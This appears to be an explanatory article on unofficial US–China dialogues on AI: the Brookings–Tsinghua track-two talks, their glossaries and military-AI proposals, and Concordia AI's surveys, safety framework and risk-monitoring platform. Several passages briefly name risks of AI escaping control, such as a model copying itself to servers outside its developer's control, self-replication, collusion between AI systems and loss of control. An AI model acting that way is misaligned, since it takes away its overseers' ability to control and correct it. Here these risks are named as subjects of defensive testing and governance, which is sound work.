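# Unofficial US–China Dialogues on AI: Brookings–Tsinghua, Concordia AI and Other Channels

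## How unofficial US–China talks on AI work and what record they leave

Unofficial US–China dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) are private meetings where American and Chinese experts, many of them former officials, discuss the technology's dangers without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run the steadiest of these dialogues, which began in October 2019. Other groups run similar meetings, and Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, does part of its AI safety work in public.

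The two governments have also discussed AI directly, beginning with a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the governments agreed to hold a continuing official dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It is hard to establish whether the unofficial talks helped bring any of this about, because the meetings are private and governments seldom explain where they got an idea.

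### Who meets, who pays and what stays private

Diplomats and scholars sort such meetings into tracks. Track one means official talks between governments, like those in Geneva. Track two means unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 mixes serving officials with people outside government. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on the work of Joseph Montville, describe the purpose of track two as helping official leaders by exploring possible solutions without the demands of formal negotiation. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, puts the typical track-two group at 15 to 20 people. It also distinguishes dialogues that aim to produce proposals for officials from those that mainly build trust among participants. The US–China talks on AI do some of both,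 but outsiders can hope to trace only the proposals.

In practice the labels are used loosely. *Avoiding Fatalism in U.S.-China Relations* (Lee and Thornton, 2023) lists the 16 participants in a track-two meeting on general US–China relations, held in May 2023 by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York organisation. Four worked in mainland China, at three universities and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The others were mostly former ambassadors, think-tank fellows, and NCAFP staff and trustees, but one was a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the US legislature. Chinese universities and institutes are largely state bodies, so the distinction between official and unofficial is even less clear on the Chinese side. One American veteran of track-two talks on military AI recalled a remark by "a Chinese official" at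 one of them.

Private foundations cover at least some of the American costs. NCAFP thanks the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Ford Foundation, the Henry Luce Foundation and the insurer Mutual of America for supporting its work, and a Luce Foundation employee was among the participants in May 2023. Lee and Thornton name no Chinese funder.

Confidentiality in these talks covers who said what and often little else. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including AI, but the organisers published both the agreed text and the delegates' names. Lee and Thornton instead attribute views only to "Chinese participants" or "U.S. participants", and they warn that their report reflects their own notes and is not a consensus document.

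Participants also discuss the talks with their own governments. Before a track-two meeting on military AI in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). A former senior US official on the team said participants usually debrief old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped the Chinese side did the same. Participants sometimes meet the other country's officials too. After a strategic security dialogue in China, the American participants met representatives of a Chinese military academy, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, the US ambassador and a deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts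 U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.

Governments tolerate this arrangement, and sometimes welcome it, because they can disown the result. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". They can take up some of what the experts produce or reject all of it. When an official floats the same idea, it is something close to an offer, and the two sides can later disagree about what was promised. This happened after the Bali summit between Biden and Xi in November 2022. At the NCAFP meeting six months later, Chinese participants complained that Washington had not carried out the agreements reached there. American participants answered that the US government's published summary described assurances and a commitment to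 work on principles, but no agreements.

The group that met in Thailand had earlier played out a scenario with two imaginary countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", in which one country's weapon kills a pilot from the other because an algorithm failed. The players soon saw that nobody would believe the death was an accident. That moved the talks from broad principles towards standards for testing military AI and the question of how one side could trust the other's investigation after a fatal accident. Translation also took time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing.

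### A worked example: restoring military contacts

Sarah Beran, former senior director for China and Taiwan on Biden's National Security Council, described to NPR in September 2026 how an idea can pass from unofficial talks to official ones. After contacts between the two militaries broke off in 2022, people in track-two meetings floated ideas for restoring them. Officials then negotiated, and Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to restore them. The example does not concern AI, but it is useful because other sources document most of the steps.

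After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between the two countries' theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea. For the next sixteen months, according to China-US Focus, the two militaries had little direct contact beyond routine channels such as defence attachés.

Lee and Thornton's June 2023 report provides a dated record of the second step. Participants at the NCAFP meeting in May had discussed this problem, and the report urged both governments to re-establish regular high-level military communications and revive the Strategic Security Dialogue, a joint civilian and military forum that had last met in June 2016. The report also described the obstacles, which was perhaps more useful to an official. The United States had imposed sanctions on China's defence minister,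 Li Shangfu. Chinese participants said that Washington would have to make some gesture on the sanctions, if not lift them, before a meeting could happen. The Americans replied that nothing prevented a phone call or a meeting alongside a larger conference.

Officials did the negotiating. In an earlier 2026 interview with The Wire China, Beran said that the US national security adviser and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, prepared the leaders' meetings, and that their channel focused partly on re-establishing military communications. Military contacts resumed soon after the leaders met at Woodside. Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (2024) reports that the two countries' top uniformed officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023 and that defence policy talks resumed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024. The previous round of those talks was in September 2021, according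 to the U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*.

The order of events fits what Beran told NPR, but it does not settle how much the unofficial meetings mattered. Restoring military contacts was an obvious goal, and the Biden administration did not need a think tank to suggest it, having made it a top priority for much of 2023. The obstacle that the Chinese participants described also went away when Beijing removed Li from office that October. Beran's account carries some weight because she received word of the meetings as a government official and had no dialogue of her own to promote. But in her interview with The Wire China, she attributed the same result to the official channel and did not mention track two. At most, the case supports the claim that unofficial meetings aired the idea, and the likely condition for it, while the two militaries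 were barely speaking.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the participants have no authority to promise anything, so their agreements don't matter. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former official, put this to Edelman, who agreed that they lack authority. Edelman said a track-two dialogue explores ideas and can never claim more access than an official one, but its participants have more time. People in government, he said, cannot hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies on every subject, so they rely on outsiders to do it. This is plausible, and Edelman has worked both inside and outside government, but it explains only why officials could use such work and leaves open how often they do. The Chinese hosts have faced the same doubt. In the 2026 podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, Xiao Qian of CISS and her guests discussed whether track two is merely talking.

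Research on other conflicts does not settle whether unofficial dialogues work. Fisher and colleagues call the spread of a dialogue's effects from participants to other groups or to policy "transfer". They found some of the evidence on effectiveness dubious and some of it missing. Their review concentrates on conflicts between ethnic, religious and other identity groups, which are a poor match for disagreements between two nuclear powers over AI.

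Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on China, objects that talks cannot replace political leadership. This objection is especially strong in the Chinese system. Beran told The Wire China that a meeting with Xi signals to every ministry that it should deliver results. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top". Defenders of track two mostly accept this, but argue that unofficial talks help officials prepare, because AI is complicated and officials will not put a subject before their leaders until they are comfortable with it. That seems right, but governments can also prepare through their own channels, as they did over military contacts, and no number of unofficial meetings could have reopened those contacts without Xi's consent.

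Some critics in Washington complain instead that the United States has to make concessions to get dialogue. They have in mind requests like the one for a gesture on Li's sanctions, although that gesture was a condition for an official meeting.

Talks on advanced AI also carry a particular danger, that participants will leak sensitive information. Guest and Williams (2024) warn of two kinds of leak in *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Safety research can contribute to this by accident. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes a system easier to control and therefore more useful to its owner, including a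 rival's army. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals, against the government's wishes, how far the country's systems have advanced. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or the other side might infer it from what is said. If one side mentions that a developer has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, the other may conclude that the developer's models are close to having it.

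Their remedy is to choose the agenda carefully. Participants can compare national regulations, outside audits of models, proposed "red lines" for AI development and ways of keeping dangerous systems out of third countries without discussing non-public technical details. For technical topics, Guest and Williams prefer those that add little to a system's usefulness, such as detecting when a model behaves abnormally or preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. They consider safety tests for evasive capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, safer to share than tests for offensive ones, such as knowledge of bioweapons. Testers often have to draw a dangerous ability out of a model before they can measure it, so a good test for an offensive ability also partly shows how to obtain that ability.

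Guest and Williams acknowledge that confining discussions to public information may make them less productive. Even a safe topic can give something away, since a delegation that keeps returning to bioweapons may seem to know something about them. The Thailand group faced this problem almost at once, because its next theme was generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. Guest and Williams do not discuss ordinary spying on attendees. The former official in DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. That reasoning is fair for messages, but it is a weak answer to the risk that attendees give away know-how.

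The balance of these risks has shifted since 2024. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026 that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent early in the year. Chinese participants now have less to learn from conversations about released models, but caution is still warranted when discussing unreleased ones.

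### Four kinds of evidence

The record of these talks consists of four kinds of source, which differ in what they can prove. Documents published by the dialogues show what both teams were willing to endorse and when, but not whether any official read them. Organisations' public work, such as reports and conferences, shows what they argued and whom they brought together, but not whether a government acted on it. Official texts show what governments said or promised, but they rarely cite outside sources, and the two sides' readouts of the same meeting may differ. Only participants' accounts can describe how an idea got from a private discussion to a ministry, but participants usually have a stake in the answer, and outsiders can seldom check what they say. For instance, one member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have been on the Woodside agenda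 without track-two dialogues.

A convincing case that unofficial talks influenced policy would need a dated unofficial text with a distinctive proposal, a later official text that adopts it, and someone inside government who can say where the idea came from. The proposal has to be distinctive because two governments facing the same danger may well arrive at an obvious idea by themselves.

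## What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began after a session on AI that CISS ran in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. After the session, Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister to propose a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a January webinar where members of both teams described their work.

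Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while he was at Brookings, said that talk of an AI arms race was then common in both capitals. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had recently convinced many people that AI was advancing very fast. Meserole worried that each country would misread the other's plans and build up its forces as a result, which could lead to a war neither wanted. He chose to begin with two countries because, in his reading of nuclear history, norms against the spread of nuclear weapons emerged between the superpowers first and then "percolated out" to everyone else. He hoped norms for military AI would spread the same way.

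Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, has led the American team since about 2023. Ryan Hass, R. David Edelman, Melanie Sisson and Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, also take part. On the Chinese side, Xiao works with Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting of CISS, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Qi Haotian of Peking University, and two retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. The funders Brookings names are the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest.

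The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026. They met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, some of them on how AI systems fail. Meserole found these the most useful, because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners itself. He said the memos helped the teams argue against rushing unfinished military systems into service, but he gave no example of a system that either country delayed.

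Schneider wrote accident scenarios in which neither team could tell which country was China and which was the United States. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two teams took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider said the choices showed what each side feared most.

### The shared understandings of April 2024

On 5 April 2024, a few weeks before officials met in Geneva, Kahl and Hass described what the experts had agreed on. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists three shared understandings about weapons:

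- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attackers must tell military targets from civilians) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain).
- These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and be responsible for it.

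The understanding on international law is the furthest from an operating rule because it restates principles that apply to every weapon. To use it as a rule, an officer would need to know how often a targeting program may mistake a bus for a troop carrier before it is unfit for use, and who decides.

The phrase "oversight or control" lets each government keep its own policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while China holds that people must be able to intervene at any time. A commander who approves a search area and then lets the weapon choose its targets might meet the American standard but not the Chinese one.

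The nuclear understanding comes closest to a rule, since it specifies one decision and the people who must make it. But it doesn't cover the systems that supply information for that decision. If a president had ten minutes to respond to an attack warning produced by AI software, the president would still make the final decision, but might have little to go on except the software's warning. The understanding also gives neither country a way to check that the other is complying. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima seven months later.

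Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), published a day after Kahl and Hass's account, reports "significant consensus" but lists none of these three points. It describes shared worries about unpredictable AI, biased algorithms and misuse by terrorists and hackers, along with working groups on terminology and on military scenarios. Brookings probably did not overstate the agreement on nuclear weapons, because Kahl repeated the claim at the webinar in front of three CISS experts and none objected.

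### The glossaries

Both teams found early on that they used the same English words to mean different things. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. CISS proposed 64 AI terms and Brookings 42, and the experts worked out joint interpretations of 25. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six. Three were names for kinds of system (weapons, unmanned, and autonomous weapons), and the others dealt with lethality, how autonomy relates to automation, and how people and machines interact.

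The teams compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had already published instead of writing common definitions of these six terms. Kahl and Hass explained that shared wording would have been a lowest common denominator. The choice was sensible because the teams had no authority to bind anyone. If an American officer and a Chinese officer ever discuss an accident, each will need to know what the other's government means by "autonomous", and a compromise definition from think tanks would not help with that. The drawback is that the comparison leaves the disagreements unresolved.

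The dialogue produced two parallel glossaries. Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) on 30 August 2024, with a warning that none of the definitions is official. The Chinese companion is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The teams then turned to risk terms. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

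Some of the newer entries are unusual. The Brookings glossary uses "existential risk" for permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population, or damage that makes half of global infrastructure or livable land unusable. Writers on AI usually set a much higher threshold, using the term for human extinction or something close to it.

The two sides' entries on "loss of control" also differ. Brookings defines the term as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also counts a system that fails to pursue the objectives people intended. It draws on a Chinese safety framework to include loss of control over knowledge, as when terrorists use a model to learn how to make a biological weapon. Americans would normally call that misuse, since the model may be doing what its user asked. If the two governments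 promised to warn each other about "loss of control," they would therefore disagree about which events to report.

### One weapon under two definitions

The entries on autonomous weapon systems reflect two official positions that are far apart. The Brookings glossary uses the Pentagon's definition of such a system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

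The Chinese glossary quotes China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five traits:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
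- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, lets people intervene at any time and complies with the laws of war.

A small armed drone might circle over a battlefield, search for tanks that match a stored pattern and dive onto one without human approval. Under the Pentagon's definition, it is plainly an autonomous weapon system because it picks and attacks its own target. It falls outside China's unacceptable category because its operator can call it off by radio, it attacks only tanks, and it does not learn or evolve during the flight.

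Without the radio, the drone is not unacceptable, because it still lacks two of the five traits. But it is not acceptable either, because nobody can intervene.

| Weapon | US definition (Brookings glossary) | Chinese categories (Tsinghua CISS glossary) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank-hunting drone that an operator can call off | Autonomous weapon system | "Acceptable", if its use is lawful |
| The same drone with no radio link | Autonomous weapon system | Neither category |
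| Weapon that kills anyone, learns as it goes and cannot be stopped | Autonomous weapon system | "Unacceptable" |

China first proposed the five traits in 2018 as its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls that definition "somewhat narrow", which understates it, since few armed forces would want a weapon that attacks regardless of target and cannot be switched off. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up much militarily. The American definition is much broader, but the Pentagon uses it to decide which weapons need special design and review, and has not proposed to ban everything it covers. So the two presidents would mean different things if they promised to prohibit "autonomous weapons".

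The Chinese experts, however, ask for more human control than the Brookings entry does. They note in their glossary that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, and they take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, including the moment before a strike. The tank-hunting drone does not meet that standard even with its radio, because the operator can only veto a strike. The Brookings entry calls for informed decisions about using the weapon, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training, so a careful decision at launch might satisfy it.

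Much of this was already public, in the Pentagon's directive and in a paper China submitted to a United Nations meeting, but the glossaries usefully put the positions side by side and add the experts' own readings where official definitions are missing. They have not settled the definition even in Washington. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

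### Proposals on military AI

In November 2025, members of both teams published proposals as well as definitions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson offers a way to think about crises caused by military AI, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao each reply under their own names. The paper is not a joint statement, and none of the four endorses the others' ideas.

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. First, a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system starts the crisis. The system then acts, the action does damage, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems of its own that can also fail. Governments cannot regulate every possible cause at once, so they need a way to rank them. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead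 count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system causes a crisis, or start with the technologies closest to deployment. Sisson says there is no reason to expect one method to work better than the others.

Kahl is more interested in what the two governments could do soon. His main worry is verification. AI software runs on both civilian and military networks, and an observer can seldom tell whether a particular drone or satellite uses it. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. This also complicates Meserole's nuclear analogy, because inspectors can count missiles. Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures that do not depend on intrusive inspection. The two militaries could agree on a common list of failure types, exchange their principles for testing AI (but not their code), and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. They could also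 set up standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system does something unintended.

Other items on Kahl's list are more distinctive. He suggests that the governments agree on ways to verify voices and texts on their crisis lines, so that neither is fooled by a deepfake of a general. In peacetime encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign aircraft, a human would have to authorise any use of weapons. He would also add to the Lima statement a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. If an official agreement ever includes one of these proposals, that would be stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence than a general principle about human control.

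Sun accepts Sisson's framework but wants more technical detail, including systematic logs of the errors that military AI makes. Sun would rank risks mainly by how close a technology is to use, while watching for immature ones that advance suddenly. The most valuable argument in Sun's reply is that in many systems the human role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene, so a government should have to show that human control is genuine. Sun thinks nuclear command and lethal targeting need strict human involvement, but some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without it.

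Xiao writes mostly about politics. She describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, citing American export controls and investment restrictions as examples. She argues that the two countries should first stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle. They should also define which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, without constantly adding to them, and work together on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety principles and best practice.

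The American and Chinese papers agree on a fair amount. Kahl and Sun both want advance notice of some military activity, though Kahl would start with exercises and Sun suggests deployments, which would reveal more. Kahl and Xiao both endorse human control over nuclear use and want official channels to work in a crisis. The papers differ mainly on trust. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", and Sun thinks technical agreements will stay fragile without it. Kahl intends his measures for countries that distrust each other, and he points out that Washington and Moscow managed arms control at the height of the Cold War. Kahl's argument is more convincing, since countries that already trusted each other would need notifications and verified phone calls less. But Xiao's complaint identifies a real obstacle, and neither American paper discusses export controls.

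The dialogue's agenda has widened beyond the battlefield. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the teams discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) lists loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security among the topics.

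CISS collected its own team's views in June 2026, after Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official AI dialogue. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five papers on AI safety, areas for cooperation, artificial general intelligence, military AI and disinformation. Xiao's paper, which dates from shortly before the Beijing meeting, proposes stronger channels for communicating about major AI incidents. Sun suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, but calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun also advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues", which is more cautious than the reply to Sisson. No American contributed, so the report is evidence of what the Chinese experts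 wanted, not of what both teams had agreed.

### What the participants concede

Xiao said at the webinar that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. She added that geopolitical tension had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited", and that each new round of sanctions made it harder to talk. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu say that the discussions between 2019 and 2024 advanced haltingly. Hass gave a similar account on Brookings' podcast in 2026, saying that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then progress came in jumps.

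The exchange of information has also been lopsided. When a journalist at the webinar asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the Americans were "still waiting" for comparable public statements from China. The glossaries cannot fill this gap, because they compare official definitions and so depend on what each government has published.

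The participants' own documents have a similar weakness. Both teams choose what to release, so the documents include almost nothing about proposals that one side rejected. Outsiders also cannot tell how close the Chinese experts are to the officials who would have to act on their ideas. CISS's 2024 report names 17 members of its team and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

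## What Concordia AI and the other exchanges have done in public

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, does most of its work in public, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua teams publish only part of what they discuss. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. Concordia tells foreigners what Chinese researchers, companies and regulators are doing about AI safety, brings foreign ideas to Chinese audiences, hosts meetings, and tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It does not field a team to negotiate shared understandings with an American one.

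### Funding and ties to the Chinese state

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), Concordia AI's survey of the field, gives the clearest account of the organisation's funding. It states that Concordia is independent and that no government or political group funds it. Companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid it consulting fees, though none connected with the survey. The statement does not name the companies or give the amounts. This omission matters more now that Concordia scores developers' models, because readers cannot tell whether it is scoring a client.

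Concordia also works closely with Chinese state bodies. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It advises on policy, and it wrote its main technical framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. These ties help it find out what regulators are thinking, but they give it a reason to be tactful. Its publications still point out gaps in Chinese developers' safety disclosures. In the 2024 survey, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek had disclosed efforts to prevent toxic content in their new models but no tests for more extreme dangers.

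### Explaining each side to the other

The first *State of AI Safety in China* came out in October 2023, and Tse shared it with other guests at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park the next month. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings and Google DeepMind. New editions followed in May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. They cover regulation, technical research, diplomacy, company practice, and expert and public opinion. The 2024 edition excludes autonomous weapons, so it overlaps little with the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries.

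Zhou, Ng and Tse counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models) over the six months to May 2024, up from an average of six over the previous seven months. Concordia's count reached 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Output has grown, but conference deadlines can inflate a single month's count, and the counts don't measure whether any developer used the papers. Most of the leading research groups in the 2024 survey were at universities.

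Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, follows events more closely and had reached its 31st regular issue by the end of October 2026. In May, a week after Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue, the special issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) compared what the two governments had announced. China's foreign ministry had given no details of the agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing had not confirmed.

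The issue also summarised recent essays by Chinese experts, with a reminder that they did not represent government policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and reports of safety incidents, but warned that China would not let the United States define the rules for assessing risk and then apply them to Chinese companies. This could have helped an American official preparing for the talks see which proposals were likely to fail.

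Concordia also brings ideas into China. In December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI at a Hong Kong conference organised by Tsinghua and a local university. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained his company's policy of tightening security as its models become more dangerous, and Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, spoke on a later panel. At the end of the session, Concordia released a draft Chinese-language guide to best practices for frontier developers, written with two Tsinghua institutes and Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI (2023) also published a summary that attributes views to speakers by name.

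In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did. Briefings on published Chinese work carry little of the risk of leaks that Guest and Williams describe, but conversations about slowing down are riskier because an engineer may have to explain how close the next model is.

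### Summits, forums and model tests

Tse attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Concordia AI published his Seoul remarks, which set out a three-stage plan. Governments would first agree on red lines, meaning risks no country should tolerate. An international network of testers would then look for early signs that a model was approaching a red line. If a model was approaching one, its developers would follow an agreed response, such as more safety research and human oversight until they could show the model was safe.

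In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a framework for developers that follows much the same design, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Each has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and restrict who can use the model. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Researchers applied the framework to 18 leading models and found none that crossed a red line. No law requires developers to follow the framework.

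Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for its evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This is an unusually concrete example of a safety method spreading from one country to another. The lab did not need a private dialogue to get Inspect, because it is open source and anyone can download it.

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Over one year, the highest risk score of any model rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. These figures track the riskiest model so far, so one high-risk release can raise them even while most models are getting safer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low, while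 scores for the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell.

The platform's 2026 results were worse. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain some of the jump.

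Concordia's public forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI gathering, bring foreign scientists together with Chinese government advisers. The 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's cabinet. They discussed open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and AI systems that improve themselves.

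On the sidelines of the 2025 conference, Concordia, CISS, the Carnegie Endowment and three other institutes held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed to set up their AI incident channel. The subjects are closely related, but the workshop's rules kept speakers' identities private, and Concordia's account includes no proposal to compare with the official text.

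### Tse's argument that China takes safety seriously

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, written for American readers of Time magazine, Tse (2025) disputes the claim that China does not care about AI safety. He thinks this claim is common in US policy and technology circles, where people conclude from it that the United States would only lose ground by regulating and that racing ahead is safer. Tse points out that Xi warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" AI risks in April 2025 and that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics. Chinese regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and they had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

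This refutes the claim that Beijing leaves AI alone. It is weaker evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese rules have mostly concerned what models say. For example, Concordia's own 2024 survey describes a national standard, likely to guide the pre-release assessments, that requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of training data and find 96 percent of them acceptable. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and weapons but has no concrete measures against them, so a company could pass without finding out whether its model would help a hacker.

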